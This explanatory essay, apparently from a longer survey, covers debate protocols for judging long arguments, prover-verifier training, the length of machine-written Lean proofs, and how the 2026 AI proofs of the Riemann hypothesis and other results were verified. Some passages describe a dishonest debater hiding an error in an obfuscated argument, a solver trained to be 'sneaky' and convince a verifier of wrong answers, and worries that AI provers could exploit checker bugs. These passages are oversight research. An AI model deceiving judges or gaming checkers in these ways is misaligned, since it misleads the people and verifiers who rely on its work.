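AI safety researchers have studied the related problem of how a person can judge an argument too long to read. In a 2018 proposal, two AI systems debate the argument. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other chooses which to dispute, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. An honest debater should win by steering the debate towards the error.

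In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which each step looks plausible but one contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for such arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Suppose x is the product of two different large primes that nobody has published, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime but doesn't find its factors. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but identifying it would be a big step towards factoring x, which no known method can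 do efficiently. An opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking the right range. The debater then divides the chosen range into ten more, and after five rounds the chance that the opponent has picked the right range every time is 1 in 100,000.

As far as either debater can tell, each of the ten claims has a 90 percent chance of being true. Multiplying these chances gives a 35 percent chance that x is prime, although both debaters know it is not. The figure of 37 percent for a proof with 100 steps is just as unreliable, because it also assumes that errors are independent.

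A guided prover could produce an obfuscated argument without intent to deceive. If it searches for decompositions whose parts all have high ratings, it will tend to find ones where the ratings miss the difficulty. ChatGPT's highest forecast in geometric analysis, which relied on a plausible reduction, went wrong in this way.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for an AI judge may become far too long to write out if each step must be simple enough for a human judge.

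### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a protocol in which one model, the prover, defends an answer. The other model, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities and doesn't need to find the error.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover declares whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
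3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover declared, the prover gains in proportion to the difference, and otherwise it loses.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and that verdict takes the place of the new probability.

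In the example of the number x, the estimator can assign each range an equal chance of being the only one that contains a factor. This gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance and the original claim no chance. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to show where the 90 percent is wrong, but it can't identify which range contains the factor either. If it picks a range at random, the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, and after another round by about one percentage point.

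The guarantee depends on stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of differing from its true answer, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of differing from its own. With d levels of decomposition, the main theorem has two parts:

- Suppose the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its decompositions, and these are ρ-stable. Then, on all but a small share of questions, an honest prover can earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
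- For any prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as desired.

Answering correctly is therefore the way to get a high payoff. The estimator's computation grows in proportion to 1/η² and exponentially with q, so each claim must split into only a few parts.

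The second part doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejection. An honest prover can lose when the only proof it knows is unstable, even if it knows the answer to every subclaim. The result also holds on average, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in every debate. The proof constructs the estimator from the correct answers, which shows that a good estimator exists but leaves open whether training would find one.

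The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and the argument for this theorem failed. Three researchers found the error, repaired the theorem and became co-authors. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Stability in mathematical proofs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support using a drug, when two thirds of them do. If there are twelve studies, eight are favourable, and two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. Picking the two at random makes each favourable study wrong with probability ¼, so ρ is 4. It stays at 4 for larger collections with the same proportions.

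An ordinary proof is much less stable because it needs all its lemmas. If each of q lemmas fails with probability ε and no two fail together, the proof fails with probability qε, so ρ = q. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and the prover keeps splitting it in half. Then ρ is 2 and d is 10, which gives an honest prover a guaranteed payoff of 1/2^11, or 1/2,048. Someone who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single error, so for a proof like this the theorem's guarantee is no better than spot checking.

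A second proof doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a theorem has two proofs with three lemmas each, and each lemma fails with probability ε. If every lemma in the first proof fails exactly when its counterpart in the second does, and no other failures coincide, both proofs fail with probability 3ε, the same as one proof alone. Viteri and DeDeo assumed in their calculation that two lines of reasoning fail independently, but stability has to hold for every possible pattern of failure.

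Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on each subclaim for their debate protocol. They propose that debaters could give Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. Debate might then be more useful for judging the evidence for an unproved conjecture, at least when many separate checks support the conjecture and none is essential.

### Training for correctness alone

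In the closest experiment to a direct test of readability, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for the same question, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on the original model's.

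The researchers then added a second model, the verifier, trained to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the solver to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and rewarded it for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. After several rounds, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. The solver was more accurate than the original but less accurate than the version trained for correctness alone. The paper calls this loss a "legibility tax".

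The verifier's score is a learned estimate of correctness, so guidance can make solutions easier to check if the checker has limited abilities. The best results came from verifiers much smaller than the solver. Training with a verifier of the same size produced accurate solutions that people found hard to follow, although the researchers couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Lean's kernel may resemble the large verifier, since it checks long arguments reliably and so doesn't push a prover towards clearer proofs.

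In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) attribute the length of machine-written Lean proofs to rewards for correctness alone. Their example is Seed-Prover's solution to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes 4,357 lines of Lean and has 16 times as many characters as the informal solution. *LeanPolish* (2026) also links proof length to rewarding only correctness.

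Length is only part of the difference. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, looked at intermediate claims in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Stating a claim once and reusing it can shorten a proof, but naming it also takes space. If the claim's own proof has size s and the claim is used u times, naming it saves space only when

(u − 1)s > u + 1.

A claim with s = 10 that is used three times saves 20 units and adds 4, while a claim used only once saves none. Aryal found that 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib and 26 percent in two human research projects. OpenAI's proofs also achieved only 31 percent of the shortening possible through reuse, compared with 73 percent in Mathlib. Lean's automatic procedures explain part of this gap, since they generate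 repetitive steps that no author can name. Among proofs that don't use these procedures, OpenAI's achieved 55 percent of the possible shortening and Mathlib's achieved 86 percent.

These measurements don't show that the extra claims confuse readers. A claim used once can still mark a stage in the argument, and 74 percent of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used just once. Machine proofs aren't always longer, either. Aryal notes that a 2021 language-model prover for Lean found proofs shorter than Mathlib's in more than a third of cases.

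Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared whole libraries. They counted facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can use them, and private results, which other files can't use. They also measured how much of each library's text is in results that it uses exactly once.

| Library | Written by | Inside facts per theorem | Text used once | Private results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
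| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

Results used only once often form chains, and in Viteri and DeDeo's model, a reader has little chance to recover from doubt in a chain. Atlas and CSLib Frontier have much more text in such results than the human-written libraries, but the other two AI-written libraries don't.

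The purpose of a proof matters too. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these have 0.89 inside facts per theorem, as many as Tau Ceti. People who want a single result apparently write proofs much as AI systems do. The similarity does not extend to private results, which make up only 3.3 percent of the archive.

### Rewriting finished proofs

If search produces an unreadable proof, another program can try to improve it, and Lean can check that the new version proves the same theorem. The simplest method removes redundant commands. In a typical training run of the prover described in *NanoProof* (2026), this simplified 59 percent of the proofs that were longer than one command.

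Gu and colleagues trained a language model to shorten proofs and applied it repeatedly, each time to the shortest version found so far. They tested it on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 and on Seed-Prover's Olympiad solutions.

| Proofs | Original length in tokens | Final length | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 from miniF2F | 334 on average | 75 on average | 87% |
| 75 from PutnamBench | 1,468 on average | 811 on average | 57% |
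| Olympiad problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% |
| Olympiad problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% |

If a 44 percent cut reduced its characters in proportion, the formal solution to the first Olympiad problem would still be about nine times as long as the informal one. Some of the shortened proofs also took Lean much longer to check, usually because a brief command to try every case had replaced a longer but faster argument. Such a proof resembles the check of six remainders for n³ − n, and a reader may learn less from it than from the original.

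Competitions also reward what is easy to measure. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the system that won the open-source language-model track of a recent contest in rewriting Lean proofs. On 60 problems, the system shortened the source and reduced the computation needed to check it, while keeping the proofs compatible with several versions of Lean. Neither source length nor checking computation measures whether a person can follow the proof.

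Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, tried to improve the structure of proofs instead. Their system picks out meaningful fragments of a finished proof and designs more general lemmas to cover them. It then proves the lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them. A language model scored the results and those of a coding agent told to restructure the same proofs. On 96 PutnamBench proofs, the average readability score was 4.18 for Proof-Refactor and 3.67 for the coding agent. On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, the scores were 4.26 and 3.99, although Proof-Refactor had removed fewer words (4.5 percent against 8.3 percent), so cutting more words evidently did not guarantee a higher readability score from this judge.

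In a human review of 28 problems, reviewers agreed with the language model on which version of the proof was better 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The reviewers rated proofs against a list of criteria, so their scores don't show whether they understood the mathematics faster or better.

Rewriting also happens after the argument has been chosen, which is probably why LEVER removed more off-topic references by penalising them during the search.

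### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of guidance. Kirchner and colleagues changed what the solver was rewarded for, while the library studies compare AI systems with people, and the two differ in much more than how they search. An unguided prover may write proofs that are just as opaque, or more so if its search is less direct.

A direct test would have the same prover attempt the same theorems with and without its learned estimates, using the same language model and budget. Mathematicians would then read the proofs without knowing which version produced them. Researchers could measure how long the readers took, whether they could explain the main idea, and whether they could adapt the argument to a slightly different theorem. For informal proofs, they could also plant errors and see how many the readers found. Repeating the test after automatically rewriting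 the proofs would show whether any difference remains.

Some suitable proofs may already exist, since VERITAS proved about as many theorems without its estimates as with them, although its searches were short. Longer searches would be a better test, but they would also leave more theorems that only one version can prove. Those theorems would have to be excluded because there would be no second proof to compare, and they might be the ones where guidance affects readability most.

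## How the major AI proofs of 2026 were checked

Nobody has run such a comparison on the largest AI proofs of 2026, but mathematicians still had to decide whether to believe them, sometimes before anyone could read them. The most extreme case was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. He released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a short note but no paper. He also had a written version, which he decided not to publish. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the fact that a real number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½.

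### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge took his direction from an easier problem, the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, which limits how many solutions an equation can have. André Weil proved that version in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary argument that constructs a polynomial equal to zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root repeated ten times (a root of multiplicity ten), there are at most 100 solutions.

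Multiplicity is hard to carry over to the whole numbers because one detects a repeated root by differentiating the polynomial, and a whole number has no obvious derivative. Alpöge writes that he and Claude had a "toy setting" in which two quite different ideas, one of them new, worked together, and that he steered the work towards a similar version of the real problem. The toy setting led to the idea of using theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a long chain would imitate multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

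Alpöge thought that this one suggestion would astonish other mathematicians. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved and may have built poor choices into the argument. He expects much shorter proofs to follow.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had published a guide to claims of this kind, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). He advised readers to ask four questions about any Lean code, especially code that an AI system wrote:

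1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard had OpenAI's October release in mind. About 45 percent of its 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, and nobody had systematically asked these questions about that code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, one manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the main theorem.

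### Reading the statement

Statement faithfulness is the question a computer can't settle, because someone has to know what the informal statement means. Buzzard's example is a Lean version of Fermat's last theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

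That mistake would stop anyone from proving the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the statement excluded 0 but mistakenly required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of something labelled "Fermat's last theorem".

Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. It requires that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s has real part ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each condition excludes. The zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, so without the condition excluding them, s = −2 would be a counterexample.

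The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis left out the condition that s is not 1, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value isn't 0, the condition is harmless but unnecessary.

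The release also proves statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. These statements originated with the release, so nobody had vetted them in advance. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. A version that included the boundary would be false, because one of these functions is the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 2^(−s), which adds a zero with real part 0 at every whole-number multiple of about 9.06i.

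A reader has to understand about twenty lines in total to know what the 17 million lines prove. Other statements depend on far more. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those lines carefully.

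He thinks the proof's existence is the best evidence that the classification's definitions are right. This makes sense for some errors. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the true group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But if the theorem says only that every simple group is on the list, it could still be proved even if an error had added an extra entry.

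### Compiling, comparing and rechecking

Even compiling the code can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem earlier in the year, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because compiling AI-written code can run commands that delete files.

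Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann hypothesis proof without errors on the day of the release, and dozens of people had done the same by the next day. Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing, for instance if one file changes a definition and makes the theorem trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that Sutherland's copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one.

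Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year and found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI prover might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent attempt this without being told to.

The usual protection is to export the proof in a plain format and run it through several checkers with different authors, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, goes further. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's log gives these results:

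| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | each of the 175,187 files | accepted all |
| lean4lean | each of the 175,187 files | accepted all, five of them after a rerun with more steps |
| nanoda | the exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | the exported proof | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

An older version of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses. The newer version supported that kind of definition.

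On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered each of Buzzard's questions and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Checking the 17 million lines took about a day because machines did nearly all of it, and the short part that people had to read was mostly a definition that specialists had already argued over.

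### The Yang–Mills committee

For the quantum Yang–Mills proof, most of the work was deciding what the theorem should say. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A Millennium Prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics in four dimensions and has a property called a mass gap. In October OpenAI produced a Lean proof of the existence part, and a committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine it before publication.

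By 3 November the committee was checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the 1,147-page written proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians objected to the secrecy. The committee began publishing the Lean proof on 10 November, though part of it was still missing.

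Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave their verdict on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

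A formal theorem could fall short here by stating only that some quantum field theory with certain general properties exists. That is much easier to prove than the intended theorem, because physicists have long known how to construct theories of particles that never interact. A kernel would accept a valid proof of either theorem.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. No proof assistant could have detected this, because missing credit does not make a proof invalid. People who knew the field's history had to find the omission. Proper credit matters for fairness, and it also helps readers check a proof, because they can compare the construction with the original.

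Douglas and colleagues saw both shortcomings as a reason to hold such material back for a short, fixed period. They still released everything else they had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. They thought a policy of delay should come from an open discussion among physicists, not from the group that applies it.

### A proof that experts could read

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, is an example of a readable AI proof of a major result. Before October 2026, mathematicians could not rule out zeros of the zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A manuscript in OpenAI's October release proves that no zero of the zeta function or of a Dirichlet L-function has a real part above 7/8.

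This means that li(x), the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x, is off by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to about x^(1/2). At x = 10^16, the two limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that number theorists had worked through the proof. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas number theorists had expected such a result to need new concepts. The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered, so the people best placed to read it already knew much of its content.

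Other researchers quickly built on the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) kept the original formulas and lowered the 7/8 bound by choosing better parameters. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gave a short proof that works in a different number system. It excludes only zeros with real parts above 599/600, but its method is new. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version, and the author then improved it. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the 7/8 theorem only as an explicit hypothesis because its author had not examined the proof.

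Most of the October release was harder to check. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) says that a journal would immediately reject most of the 722 manuscripts as unreadable, and lists three withdrawals and twelve corrections by mid-October.

### Why the Riemann proof was so hard to read

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, a few days after the certification, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Nothing in the public record shows that Claude's learned estimates are the reason the proof doesn't explain the result, though a prover that follows such estimates might well produce a proof like this. Alpöge's account describes an analogy and a series of partial results, but not the odds Claude assigned to any lemma or the approaches it dropped because they looked unpromising. The August zeta-function session did leave a record of Claude's doubts.

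The length also has simpler explanations. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) found that it follows the broad strategy of the human proof. Number theorists have understood that strategy for about thirty years. AI systems evidently write enormous Lean proofs even when someone else has already found the argument.

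Alpöge also published within a week of finishing. On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau released a version that he and others at Anthropic had rewritten with Claude. It has about 300,000 lines, 58 times fewer than the original, and a compact edition has only about 76,000. So much of the original length had little to do with the theorem's difficulty. (The rewritten version uses a different release of Mathlib, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the two statements are equivalent.)

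Comparing the Riemann proof with the quasi-Riemann proof doesn't isolate the effect of human guidance on readability either. According to Quanta's reporting, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an expert steered Claude for months towards the unreadable Riemann proof, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Guidance could explain the difference in readability, but so could the much greater difficulty of the full hypothesis, the use of different models, or the fact that OpenAI wrote up its result as a paper.

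### Understanding and certainty

Some critics doubt that a proof nobody understands should count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. They write that mathematicians prize proofs because a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, each reader can go through the argument alone. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because the Lean community certified it is relying on testimony, as they would for a fact about a distant star.

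Anybody who has a computer with enough memory can run con-leche on the Lean proof in a few minutes, so nobody has to take the community's word for it. The reader still has to trust the checker, though, and learns nothing about why the primes behave as they do. Readers of long human proofs are often in a similar position, since they usually trust the results a proof cites without checking them.

Terence Tao objects more to what mathematicians reward than to how they define proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually learned something others could use, so credit for the solution also rewarded the other stages. If AI systems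 speed up the first two stages far more than the others, proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages. Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes in *If math is more than proof* that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that solving an open problem has earned.

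Tao applied this scale on the day of Alpöge's release, when two other AI-assisted results also came out. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), he ranked the three by how well people had digested them. He put a result about the Euler equations for fluids first because it had a readable paper as well as Lean code. A result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which had a clear strategy but needed a proper write-up, came second, and the Riemann hypothesis result came last.

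In September, Tao (2026) had also worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil a famous problem as a source of new ideas. The work that followed in the first ten days after the Riemann proof is some evidence against this. Besides Sernau's shorter version, McBurnett lists a 265-page exposition directed by Michael Rubinstein, a 73-page account that states which steps are assumed without proof, and an interactive map of the proof. Axiom extended the method to more families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis had also led to simpler proofs within days.

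However, AI systems wrote much of this material, and nobody has tested how well its readers understand the proof. Tao warns that AI-written mathematics often explains trivialities at length and the new ideas too briefly, and the opening of Alpöge's 250,000 pages fits that description. Tao adds that even a polished exposition can be easy to read but hard to learn from, because it lacks the awkward passages that show readers of a human proof where the author struggled.

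Defenders of machine checking mostly start from a different value. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him is the "unparalleled reliability" of mathematics. He has reason to distrust refereeing. Referees spent years on his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, and would say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. He then led a project to check it formally. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expected Alpöge's proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) also rates checking in Lean above human checking.

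A coincidence on 20 November supports them. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The readable proof was wrong and the unreadable one was right. (The expert may have found some of the same problems, of course, since he had not endorsed the draft.)

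The withdrawals from OpenAI's release are weaker evidence. All three withdrawn manuscripts that Buzzard mentions lacked Lean code, but so did about 55 percent of the release. Three manuscripts picked at random would all lack it about 17 percent of the time (0.55³). Buzzard also attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, so they may amount to a single failure.

A kernel check is stronger evidence than refereeing only for the theorem in the Lean file, and may not be evidence for the accompanying paper at all. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Lean had therefore not checked the argument in the paper. Asher found milder differences in the proof of Fermat's last theorem, but no errors. Many of its intermediate results are more specialised than those in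 the papers they come from.

Tao doesn't dispute that formal verification establishes correctness, but he disagrees with the defenders of machine checking about what should count as finished work. He suggests that a result should not be published until its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's proof was certainly correct on 21 November, but by Tao's standard it was probably incomplete. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that ten days later, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.
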